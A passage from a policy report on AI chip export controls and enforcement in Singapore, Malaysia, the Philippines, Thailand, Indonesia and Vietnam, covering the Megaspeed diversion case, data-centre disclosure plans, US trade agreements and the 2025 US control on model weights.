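Listing the chips would solve most of this. The company would then need a permit for every export above the threshold, regardless of what it knew, and officers could detain any shipment that lacked one. In July 2025 the ministry presented the directive as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add American AI chips to the strategic items list. When Baker McKenzie wrote about the directive, the list had last been updated on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive.

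The listing does not appear to have happened by late November 2026. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Malaysia's digital minister was asked about the controls that month and named the 2010 Act and the additional requirements of July 2025. He did not mention a listing, though he would have had good reason to if there had been one. This evidence is indirect, so an exporter should still check the current list.

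### What the Megaspeed affair exposed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips American officials checked in June 2025, has a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. It reportedly bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it helped divert chips to China and whether it made false declarations when buying servers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither government had charged it by late November 2026.

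Singapore started its investigation in February 2025. The US Commerce Department had started its own in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales data in May 2025, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not supply. The Justice Department now leads the US criminal investigation.

The affair drew attention to how little Malaysia required of its data centres. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that companies need no licence to import AI chips and that data centres do not have to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's terms were stricter in this respect than Malaysian law. They required its cloud partners to provide some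 customer information and capped their Chinese business at 49 per cent.

The investment bank MIDF saw this freedom as an advantage. When the directive came out in July 2025, it told clients that the directive would have "zero impact" on data centres in Malaysia, because they would face no new restrictions unless they moved the hardware abroad (The Sun Malaysia, *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*). That assessment was correct, but it also meant that the directive did not stop a customer in China from using chips that stayed in Malaysia.

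The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). On 10 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the company was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Two days later he added that if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see which law the government would use to investigate it. He seems to have been largely right about the law, though many people thought his response was weak. Even if the report is true, the chips had not left the country, so neither the Act's permit rules nor the directive would apply.

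The government's position then changed quickly. On 13 November the ministry denied that it had cleared anyone and said it was asking customs whether importers had re-exported any chips. By 18 November CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* described Speedmatrix as under investigation. On 23 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List; two of the seven are Malaysian. The next day Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data centre not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

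That advice could be more effective than any permit rule, because an operator that ignores it risks losing its own supply of chips. But the advice has no obvious basis in Malaysian law, and Speedmatrix could lose its premises without a Malaysian authority finding that it did anything wrong.

### Singapore's complaint about American help

Singapore had difficulty obtaining evidence. On 12 November its home affairs ministry said that police had asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025 for help in obtaining records from Super Micro. The ministry said it had received "limited information or assistance in respect of the company", according to a statement quoted in RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026). Super Micro disputes this, saying that it cooperated with the authorities in Singapore,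 Taiwan and the United States, and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated the complaint more mildly on 24 November, saying that not all of the information had been forthcoming. The Justice Department declined to add to its earlier statement about the Super Micro arrests, and the FBI did not reply, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. American prosecutors may have had a legitimate reason to withhold information, since they were running their own criminal case and prosecutors often hold back evidence that could alert suspects.

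Whatever its cause, the delay hampered enforcement. Singapore warned a former Megaspeed executive and barred her from returning but did not charge her. The United States was pressing Asian governments to stop diversion while one of them said it couldn't get the American records it needed. Malaysia had a related complaint. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, Johari said that he had not seen the shipping documents that would prove a re-export, and that Washington should tell Malaysia which companies intended to bring chips in. Customs should already have Malaysia's own export declarations, but an import licence requirement would have given the ministry the buyers' names without Washington's help.

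The table shows how far each country's rules would have applied to the forty servers in November 2026, assuming they were on neither control list.

| What happens to the servers | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| A company imports them | General import permit, with no check on end use | No chip licence |
| A tenant rents their computing power to a Chinese company | Probably outside the strategic goods law | No duty to disclose the customer |
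| The owner sells them abroad and suspects no weapons use | No strategic goods permit | No notice on a plain reading of the directive |
| The owner sells them abroad and suspects a nuclear weapons use | Permit needed | 30-day notice, then possibly a permit |
| The buyer lied to the supplier about the end user | Prosecution for fraud | Not covered by the directive |

### Counting chips and reading meters

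Johari announced on 12 November that a new Malaysian law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Fifty-five of the 117 approved projects had begun operating. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data-centre bill that it expects to bring to parliament in 2027. Johari said the disclosure duty will cover only chips under American export control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

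Electricity data alone would be a weak test of whether servers are still in a data centre. Suppose a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. Forty servers then draw between 80 and 400 kilowatts. If the meter shows 120, the hall may contain twelve busy servers, with the other twenty-eight in Shenzhen, or all forty, with five busy and thirty-five idle. Only a reading below 80 would show that some servers were missing or switched off, and the owner could avoid it by running old machines in their place. In a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, the forty servers would account for at most 0.4 per cent of the load, so nobody would notice their absence on the main meter.

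The Vanguard USA reports that Tom's Hardware, a technology site, similarly called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. Power data is more useful for detecting large false claims, such as a company saying it runs 10,000 chips in a building with an electricity supply for 1,000. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for power they reserve but don't use, which would make it slightly more expensive to use an empty data centre as cover for importing chips.

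Chip counts are more promising if someone checks them. The number of chips a company has imported should equal the number on site plus the number it has exported or scrapped. A total alone is easy to fake, because a company can replace an expensive chip with a cheap one without changing the count. Officials would need the model and serial number of each chip. Johari did not say whether operators would have to provide these or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

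An inspector with a list of serial numbers wouldn't need to check every server. If twenty-eight of the forty servers are missing and the inspector asks to see five chosen at random, the chance that all five are there is about 1 in 800. If only four are missing, the chance is 57 per cent, so a small theft would probably escape one visit but would be much less likely to escape several. Tampering with serial numbers is possible, but it takes more effort than lying on a form.

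Whoever owns the servers should be responsible for the count, and the operator should report which tenants it has, because many operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that these operators may know little about who uses the computing power. Johari said that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them, though six days later he said he had seen no documents that proved it.

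Neither test detects rentals, and location checks don't either. To detect them, officials need customer records, and the ministry had none for Chinese customers in November. It says it will collect this information under the new disclosure requirements. Tan suggests a confidential reporting channel, since most operators have promised their clients secrecy. A legal duty to report would help operators, because confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

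### Enforcing another state's controls

In February 2025, well before the November rule, Singapore's foreign minister said that the country had no legal duty to enforce other states' unilateral measures but would follow internationally agreed regimes, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). Lawrence Wong repeated this position in November 2026 but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around the American controls.

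The argument for Singapore enforcing only the export controls that many states have agreed on is partly about consent. Singapore's parliament did not choose the American chip threshold, and the Commerce Department can change it without consulting Singapore. If Singapore enforced American rules automatically, a decision in Washington could make conduct a crime in Singapore. China also has export controls that apply abroad, and a port that enforced both countries' rules could be ordered by one to stop a shipment and punished by the other for stopping it. Enforcing only widely agreed controls is also a simple rule that the American and Chinese governments can both understand.

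Johari made the opposing argument that "you have to comply with the US rules and regulations" if you want the chips. Malaysia does not make them, and much of its investment depends on getting them. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2 per cent of the total, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Bankers told the same newspaper that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, a commentary by Gerald Mako, warns that a country could lose access to American technology if it enables diversion, and could lose Chinese investment if it leans too far towards Washington.

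Access to supply gives a government a strong reason to cooperate, but it doesn't create a legal duty or require local police to enforce foreign law. A government can instead make the conduct an offence under its own law. Singapore does this indirectly through its fraud cases. Listing AI chips as controlled goods would do it more directly, since local officials would then decide who gets a permit and could refuse American demands they thought unreasonable. The sovereignty argument is much weaker against a control that a state adopts itself, even under pressure.

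Wong said Singapore was also working with Washington on sharing information and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", but he gave no details. If this means American officers inspecting data centres in Singapore, the country would need fewer staff of its own and would formally preserve the principle, but many people would consider foreign inspectors more intrusive than a new entry on a control list.

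Malaysia's planned disclosure law would depend even more on American rules, since it would apply only to chips that the United States controls. Operators would have to read American regulations to learn their duties under Malaysian law, and those duties would change whenever the United States amended its list. Malaysia could instead copy the current American threshold into its own law and revise it when it chose. Officials could then also count powerful chips from other countries, which the current plan leaves out.

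## Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines: new control systems in stages

Singapore and Malaysia had working export control laws that fitted AI chips badly, while several of their neighbours are still building theirs. The Philippines adopted a full control list at the start and is applying it to activities in stages, beginning with exports. Thailand and Indonesia are adding items in stages, beginning with nuclear goods. Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade in 2025. The order matters for AI hardware because a country that mostly imports its chips needs early control over their resale, and neither staging by activity nor staging by item has put that first.

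### The Philippine timetable

The Philippines has the best-documented timetable of the four. Janice Sacedon-Dimayacyac, who directs the country's licensing office, gives most of the dates in the manual by Michel and colleagues.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Officials begin consulting on a law | 2005 |
| Strategic Trade Management Act becomes law | 13 November 2015 |
| A committee starts work on the implementing rules | 2016 |
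| Ministerial council approves the rules and control list | 31 August 2017 |
| Government publishes them | 25 September 2018 |
| Exports come under control | 2020 |
| Transit and transhipment | 2024 |
| Re-export | 2025 |
| Brokering, finance, transport and technical assistance | 2026 |
| Imports | 2028 |

The Philippine law took ten years. Legislators filed bills in three successive Congresses, and the second attempt ended in deadlock. In 2012 the authorities arrested Parviz Khaki and Daniel Frosch in the Philippines. Investigators linked the two men to a network supplying nuclear-related materials to a sanctioned country. The arrests showed that smugglers could use the Philippines as a base. The president's office then negotiated a version of the bill that the ministries could accept.

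When the Act passed, there was still no licensing office that could take applications. The trade department formed a core group to run the new Strategic Trade Management Office, but the draft rules still lacked most of the procedures for registration, licensing, penalties and appeals. After studying the systems of the EU and six countries, the committee spent nearly two years filling these gaps. The council then approved the rules, but collecting the signatures of its 14 cabinet members took another year. Some members had objected that the rules overlapped with their departments' powers, or that the agencies had no agreed way of working together.

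Little of this delay was technical. The control list, which needs the most expertise, was largely a copy of the EU's. The year spent waiting for signatures fits well with Todd Perry's argument in *Strategic Trade Controls in Southeast Asia* (Pryor and Fujii, eds., 2021) that when a state has the resources but fails to build the core of a control system, the usual reason is that senior leaders are not pushing for it.

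After the rules came out, the office phased them in by activity to give companies time to comply. It got plenty of practice because the country was already a major exporter of semiconductors and electronics. The recorded value of strategic goods exports rose from $3.6 million in 2020 to $4.5 billion in 2021 and $13.9 billion in 2022. The office was more likely recording more of an existing trade, as more companies registered, than seeing the economic benefits of a strong system, which is how Sacedon-Dimayacyac presents the rise.

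The Philippine timetable suits a country that makes sensitive goods better than one that imports them. If a Manila company imported AI servers and sold them abroad, the sale would be a re-export, and the Philippines began controlling re-exports only in 2025, ten years after the Act. The office plans to start licensing imports in 2028.

### An application in Manila

If the servers are on the list, the company first registers with the office, which has 30 days to decide and can take 30 more if it needs further documents. The company then applies for an individual authorisation, which takes up to 30 days to obtain, covers one buyer and lasts two years. A company with an approved compliance programme can instead apply for a global authorisation, which can take 90 days to obtain, covers several buyers and lasts five years.

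The office's staff check the classification and stated use, and can ask a committee of national research institutes for help, much as South Korean officials can ask their technical institute. They also screen the buyer and destination, and enter the results in a risk matrix. Low-risk cases are approved on normal conditions and medium-risk cases on special conditions. High-risk cases go to the interagency committees, and extreme-risk cases are refused.

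The servers may not be on the Philippine control list. The Philippines copies the EU list and updates its copy every year, but the EU entries may not cover Nvidia's AI processors, a problem Singapore shares. However, the Philippines has two ways to control items missing from the EU list that Singapore's law lacks or has not used. A separate annex lists goods that the Philippines controls independently of the EU, and the country's catch-all control covers military uses as well as weapons of mass destruction.

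In 2023 the office used the catch-all to issue a circular requiring individual licences for exports of servomotors (small motors that hold a precise position), after Philippine-made ones were found in drones in conflict areas. To do this, it needed registered exporters to receive the circular and staff to handle the applications. The office could probably treat AI servers in the same way if it had evidence of military use.

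Philippine law also counts sending software or technology electronically as an export, as Pryor and Fujii's Philippine contributors explain, and the rules on brokering and technical assistance apply to Filipinos who work abroad. Renting out the servers in Manila to a foreign customer would still probably fall outside the law, as it would in Singapore.

### Thailand starts with Category 0

Thailand passed a law on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction in 2019 but took seven years to begin requiring permits for dual-use exports. Since 30 July 2026, companies have needed a permit to export or re-export items in Category 0, which contains nuclear-related goods, according to The Nation Thailand, a Bangkok newspaper. The Department of Foreign Trade opened its online licensing system a month earlier, so companies could apply before the deadline.

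An exporter has to check both the customs code and the technical specification of its product:

1. It looks up the product's customs code. If the code is not one of those linked to Category 0, the new requirement does not apply.
2. If the code is linked to Category 0, the exporter compares the product with the technical criteria, using a classification tool on the department's website.
3. If the product meets the criteria, the exporter must obtain a licence before it completes customs procedures.
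4. If only the code matches, the exporter enters "Exempt 99" on the customs declaration and ships without a licence.

The code tells customs which shipments to look at, and the specification tells the exporter whether a licence is needed.

"Exempt 99" serves the same purpose as the "no licence required" certificate in some other systems, but the exporter declares the exemption itself. This is quick and requires no work from the department, but a dishonest exporter could claim that a controlled machine falls below the threshold. Customs would at least have a record of the claim, which would make it hard for the exporter to say later that it did not know the rules. Officers could also pick some of these shipments for a technical check.

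The forty AI servers could leave Bangkok without a dual-use permit under this first phase. Thailand's Category 0 matches the nuclear category of the EU list. If the rest of Thailand's numbering also follows that list, chips belong in Category 3 (electronics) and servers in Category 4 (computers). The department called the nuclear phase the first, which implies that others will follow, but The Nation Thailand reports no date for them, so controls on computers may not be imminent. Adding the two categories would not necessarily control AI servers, because Thailand would also need an entry based on the kind of performance AI uses.

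The same procedure would work well for AI servers once there was an entry for them. The exporter would look up the code for computers, add up the total processing performance of the chips and compare it with the threshold. Thailand could therefore use the nuclear phase to test the software and train customs officers for a much larger trade. The test would be limited, because few Thai companies export nuclear-related goods and most of those that use the form may only be claiming the exemption.

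### Indonesia before a control system

Indonesia is the clearest current example of a state starting without a control system. In 2021 it belonged to none of the four regimes and had no specific rules on strategic trade, according to a chapter by Alfian Chaniago, as summarized in Pryor and Fujii. He argued that Indonesia still had some means of controlling strategic items, and that the customs service was one of the enforcers.

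In Indonesia, the relevant powers are spread across several agencies. The nuclear regulator, BAPETEN, deals with nuclear materials, the communications ministry with digital infrastructure, and customs with declarations at the border. None of them is responsible for deciding whether a foreign buyer should receive an AI server. Indonesian officials do know how to stop goods from leaving, because the country has restricted exports of critical minerals for economic reasons.

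Indonesian police can investigate only once they suspect an offence. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) reports that the FBI asked them to look into suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed. Without a control on chips, Indonesian prosecutors would presumably have to find a false customs declaration or some other ordinary crime.

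The government's statistics are not much help either. Indonesia imported $3.3 billion of semiconductors in the first seven months of 2026, about a fifth more than a year earlier. Its exports of semiconductor devices and circuits rose from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025, according to CNA. That rise is not necessarily suspicious, because the export figure covers every kind of chip, including those that Indonesian factories assemble for cars and telephones. Habib Abiyan Dzakwan of CSIS Indonesia has urged the government to find out how many AI chips the country imports, who uses them and in which data centres. The government could start this work before it has an export control law.

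### The strategic trade plan

Indonesia's trade minister, Budi Santoso, described the country's plan at a regional export control forum in Jakarta on 16 September 2026. The Chinese-language newspaper Shangbao Indonesia reports that discussions have started with the nuclear sector (*印尼战略贸易监管从核领域启动*, 2026). BAPETEN is leading a preliminary study of the items involved, and the Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs oversees the wider work.

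The Indonesian trade ministry's priorities are to settle which agency has which powers, design simple procedures that do not overburden companies, and connect the new framework to existing systems. The first two address problems that delayed the Philippines. If Indonesian ministers settle their overlapping powers before they write the rules, they may avoid the year their Philippine counterparts spent collecting signatures.

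Budi named AI, semiconductors and critical minerals as fast-moving fields in which Indonesia has to balance market access against security. He said the framework would come in stages but gave no date for controlling any of them. In September 2026 Indonesia was therefore roughly where the Philippines had been in 2005, when officials began consulting each other, though it could copy much more from its neighbours than the Philippines could then.

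Starting with nuclear items has some advantages. Resolution 1540 already requires Indonesia to control them, BAPETEN already employs people who understand them, and few companies will complain. But choosing BAPETEN limits what the government can learn for later stages, because engineers who classify reactor parts learn how to run a licensing procedure but not how to assess a computing cluster. In Thailand the trade department runs the nuclear phase itself, so the same staff could move on to computers.

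### Three measures for data centres

Indonesia responded to the new American licence requirement on a separate and much faster track. On 27 November, eleven days after the US announcement, the communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, set out three measures. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) lists them:

- ministries and agencies will agree on a single national position;
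- the government will keep enforcing its rules on digital infrastructure and strengthen their governance;
- officials will ask Washington to clarify how the rule and its licences work, so that compliant Indonesian companies can keep buying chips.

The second measure contains the part most relevant to control. Meutya wants data-centre operators to follow two principles, "Know Your Customer" and "Know Your Customer's Workload", by finding out who is renting their computers and for what purpose. The principles deal with rented computing, which the strategic trade plan does not yet address and no nuclear list would ever cover.

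For now, the know-your-customer principles seem to be a request. Meutya said that the government urges operators to know their customers, and Jawa Pos's *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) also quotes her as encouraging them to do so, although the newspaper calls the principles an obligation. Neither account mentions a form, a deadline or a penalty. An operator could agree with the minister and still keep a doubtful but profitable tenant on the same terms.

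The first principle is much easier to follow than the second. An operator can ask a customer for its company registration and the names of its owners. To learn what the customer is computing, the operator mostly has to ask, because looking inside the customer's files would breach their contract and encryption may prevent it anyway. The operator can observe some signs from outside, such as hundreds of chips running at full power for weeks and constantly exchanging data. This may mean the customer is training a large model, but it would not show who the model was for. The government would do better to make customer records compulsory first and ask for workload declarations only from customers renting above a certain amount of computing power.

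### Vietnam's decree

Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade in 2025. Pryor and Fujii report that participants at a regional seminar in 2020 had counted Vietnam among the countries slower to build a robust system. Thu Pham, who wrote their chapter on Vietnam, described the government as willing to cooperate against weapons of mass destruction but facing new difficulties as the country moved from ordinary commercial goods to high-tech products.

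Ministers can amend a government decree without waiting for a new statute. This would be useful for AI chips, because performance thresholds need frequent revision. However, a decree can only use powers that existing laws provide, and heavy criminal penalties usually need a statute.

Even with a decree in place, whether forty servers leaving Haiphong need a licence depends on whether a list issued under it includes a threshold that AI servers exceed, and whether a named authority is ready to take the application. For files such as model weights, it depends on whether the definition of export includes an upload or remote access. The Philippine and Thai cases show that it can take several years after the legal text is issued before a company can obtain a permit.

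### What the trade agreements require

Indonesia made its most direct commitment on AI chips in the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), which Presidents Prabowo Subianto and Donald Trump signed on 19 February. In Article 5.2, Indonesia agrees to regulate sensitive technology through the existing multilateral regimes, to "align with U.S. export controls" and to ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". Backfilling means selling to a customer whom American companies may no longer supply. Budi linked the strategic trade plan to these commitments.

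The same article commits Indonesia to cooperate, within its own law, in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List. This could matter sooner than the strategic trade plan, since Washington can add a chip trader to the list in a day. Indonesia would still need authority under its own law to stop the dealings.

The signed agreement takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. It is not clear that they have exchanged these notices. The main text sets no deadline for the export control commitments, although it gives Indonesia two years to ban imports made with forced labour. An annex has a further article on export controls. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

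Malaysia accepted stronger wording in October 2025. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) commits it to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". American chip controls are mostly unilateral, so this wording covers them. Indonesia could try to argue that "U.S. export controls" in its own agreement means only those that the regimes have agreed, though the clause mentions the regimes separately. Malaysia has more protection when leaving its agreement, because termination takes 180 days.

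Both governments are to act through their "domestic regulatory process". Until Malaysia makes its own rule, therefore, a Malaysian trader who ignores an American control does not break Malaysian law. Malaysia does not appear to have added AI chips to its strategic items list in the thirteen months after it signed, so the stronger wording has not produced quick results.

Cambodia reached its own trade agreement with the United States on the same day as Malaysia. The US Trade Representative's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says only that the two countries will strengthen their cooperation, including on export controls. In return, BIS removed Cambodia from Group D:5, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*. Companies from countries in that arms-embargo group face the tightest chip controls. The removal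 followed the policy that the White House announced with the trade agreement.

The Indonesian and Malaysian agreements also make it harder for a government to license imports of AI servers, a useful control because it would show who had bought them. Both agreements forbid import licensing that restricts American goods or makes them less competitive. A short registration form with automatic approval would probably be acceptable, but a slow licence that officials could refuse might not be, even if it was meant to stop the diversion that worries the US government.

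### Coercion or a missing incentive

The argument that these agreements coerce governments rests mainly on how they came about. Associated Press' *A new U.S. trade deal with Indonesia secures fossil fuels* (2026) reports that the United States had threatened Indonesian goods with a 32 per cent tariff and lowered it to 19 per cent in the agreement. *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, by the law firm DFDL, notes that clauses binding Indonesia far outnumber those binding the United States. The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025) reports that even Malaysia's trade ministry, when defending its own agreement, called it a measured response to unilateral American tariffs, which comes close to saying that Malaysia would not have signed without them.

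Critics also object to the agreement's content. *US trade deal could compel Indonesia to pick sides* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Tenggara Strategics in The Jakarta Post, argues that Articles 5 and 6 could test Indonesia's tradition of non-alignment. It quotes Article 5.1, under which Indonesia is to match American import restrictions on third countries. The Malaysian politician Azmin Ali called the equivalent article in his country's agreement its "most damaging clause", according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*.

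These critics are partly right, but they overstate the effect of Article 5.1. That article deals with imports, and the Tenggara analysis leaves out the words that limit Indonesia's duty to measures that Washington has notified and that address a shared concern "identified by the Parties". The export control clause in Article 5.2 has no such condition and is stricter for chips.

The opposite view is that the agreements supply a missing incentive. Resolution 1540 has required export controls since 2004, yet Indonesia was still discussing them 22 years later. A country that makes few sensitive goods gains little from controlling them, while its ministries bear the cost. Participants in the seminar that Pryor and Fujii describe argued that developing countries benefit mainly from high-tech imports and the trust of suppliers. The agreements are meant to make that benefit explicit. If Washington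 judges that Indonesia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when administering its own export controls.

The word "may" is the weak point. In November 2026, nine months after Indonesia signed and thirteen months after Malaysia did, the United States began requiring chip licences for both countries. Nvidia then reportedly stopped its partners from shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whose control systems are at very different stages. Trump has also threatened American companies that build data centres abroad with a "tremendous tax", according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). An Indonesian official seeking a budget for a licensing office could not point to any clear gain in access to chips so far.

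The coercion argument was partly tested when the US Supreme Court found parts of the tariff programme unlawful, though Trump reimposed tariffs under a different authority. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement's security clauses would outlast any weakening of the tariff terms. Seven months after the signing, Indonesia was still presenting its strategic trade plan as a way to meet its commitments, which suggests that the tariff threat was not its only motive. Its decision to start with nuclear items also suggests this, since they are not Washington's main worry about Indonesia in 2026.

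Coercion therefore seems to explain the signatures better than it explains the work done since. The incentive view may still prove right, but only if the United States makes the reward predictable, for example by publishing the steps that would let a country leave the group of five. A government would have a much better reason to set up a chip threshold, a licensing desk and customer records if it knew that doing so would end the licence requirement.

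### Building in stages or starting with chips

The table compares how far each of the four countries could control the sale of forty AI servers abroad in November 2026.

| Country | Legal basis | What comes first | Sale of forty AI servers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Act of 2015 | Exports of all listed items | Licence if they match the copied EU list or the catch-all applies |
| Thailand | Law of 2019 | Nuclear-related items | No permit under the first phase |
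| Indonesia | Plan under discussion | Nuclear-related items | No strategic trade licence |
| Vietnam | Decree of 2025 | Depends on the lists issued under it | Depends on the lists issued under it |

The best argument for introducing controls in stages is that officials can learn from their mistakes while those mistakes do little harm. A new office will lose documents, misread specifications and take too long. These failures would inconvenience a few exporters if the office were handling ten applications for nuclear parts, but investors may go elsewhere if they affect every server leaving a growing data-centre industry. Companies also need time to appoint someone who understands the rules, and a government that enforces too much too early may have to suspend the law.

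But these systems take years to put in place. If Indonesia passed a law in 2027 and then moved as slowly as Thailand, it would first require permits for nuclear items in 2034, and for chips only later. At the Philippine pace, it would license exports from 2032 and re-exports from 2037. Companies commonly write off AI servers over about five or six years, so most of those arriving in Indonesia today would be obsolete before officials had the power to ask where they were being sent.

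These dates are probably too pessimistic, because Indonesia can copy its neighbours' rules and is under more pressure than they were. Even if the delays were half as long, controls would not cover re-exports of chips until about 2032.

Alternatively, the government could adopt a separate chip control first. Malaysia's directive of July 2025 shows that a ministry can write one quickly, though it relied on a weapons catch-all and on the exporter's suspicions. India's first strategic list of 1995 is a better legal model because the government issued it under ordinary trade policy. Indonesia could perhaps do something similar with the powers it uses to restrict mineral exports. The rule would need only a performance threshold, a short application naming the buyer and the servers' serial numbers, and a customs code with an exemption like Thailand's.

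Such a control would need few staff, because a country with several dozen data centres does not re-export AI servers every day. It would also match Indonesia's immediate risk, which involves imported chips. But it could not replace the rest of the system. Perry acknowledges that some analysts would judge a system by the risks it faces, but he argues that every state needs the same basic capabilities before it can reduce those risks further.

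The objections are mostly political. A chip control introduced before any nuclear control would look like a favour to Washington. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), Meutya stresses that Indonesia is non-aligned and that its use of chips breaks no international law. A chip control alone would also not fulfil Resolution 1540. The temporary rule could become permanent, and ministers could lose interest in the rest of the system once chips were arriving again.

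Indonesia can start licensing the resale of AI servers now, through the trade ministry, while BAPETEN works on nuclear items, because the two jobs need different specialists. A small chip desk in the ministry would give its staff practice in checking buyers, which they will not get from the nuclear phase. Indonesia could ease the political difficulty by setting the licensing threshold itself and applying it to chips from every country, including China.

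Officials at even a well-run chip desk would see only the servers that someone declares for export. Meutya's customer checks matter more for servers that stay in Jakarta or Batam but are used by customers abroad, and the government could make those checks compulsory well before it finishes a general control list.

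## Model weights: the US control of 2025 and its removal

An Indonesian office controlling chip exports could work from customs declarations, but companies file none when they send model weights abroad. In January 2025 the United States tried to control such transfers by adding the weights of the most advanced models to its control list as entry 4E091. It never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, so there is no record of how the control would have worked in practice. The entry's text is still detailed enough for another state to learn from.

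### What entry 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control models based on what they could do, but used the amount of computation in their training as a proxy. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). This total included fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, but not collecting and preparing the training data.

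A compute threshold is practical because developers plan the number of operations before training, so they know early whether they will need a licence. Officials can test a model's abilities only once its weights exist, and by then someone may have copied them.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from, and active parameters are the weights it uses to process each one. Processing the token takes about two of these operations, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four. A model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or 9.9 × 10^25. This is just below the threshold, and training on one trillion more tokens would put the model above it.

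If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, 30,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about three months. The trading company's forty servers, with eight H100s each, would need about 25 years. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not think any model met the criteria when it issued the rule, but it expected the next generation of models to meet them.

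### Open models and the limits of the threshold

The entry did not cover weights that their developer had published. BIS judged the benefits of open models to outweigh the risks "for now". Independent researchers could study the models' safety, and small companies could use them to build products such as translation tools. BIS also thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, whose weights only the developer and its chosen partners hold.

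A company could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without a licence, provided the fine-tuning stayed within a limit. BIS's explanation of the rule gives the limit as 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher. Mondaq gives it as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent, so an exporter would have had to check the text of the list entry.

BIS also meant to release closed models that were weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. The note in the control list that was supposed to do this released a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than were needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. This test works badly when open developers are efficient. By the formula above, DeepSeek trained its open V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. If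 an open model trained with that few operations had caught up with a controlled American one, the note, read literally, would not have released any controlled models.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get more from each operation, because models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations come to match the capabilities of those the threshold was meant to cover. A government can lower the threshold, but it then has to license more companies, many of which make harmless products.

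### Licences, storage and staff

An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, or to pass them to someone else within a foreign country. BIS would normally refuse the licence, except for the eighteen allies and partners that also had almost unrestricted access to chips. It argued that if a terrorist group obtained the weights once, it could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than a customer who only sends it questions.

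Under a licence exception, companies based in the United States or the eighteen allied countries could keep weights in most other countries if the facility met BIS's security guidelines, according to AGORA's archived copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An American developer could have stored a model in a suitable Malaysian data centre without a licence, but it could not have given the file to a Malaysian company there. Compliance with the security guidelines was not due until January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule.

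The control did not restrict ordinary use of the models. A customer in Bangkok could send questions to an American model over the internet, because the weights stayed on the developer's server. Employees of any nationality at American and allied companies could also work with the weights without the licence that American law often requires for showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague.

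### Models trained abroad and the warning to cloud providers

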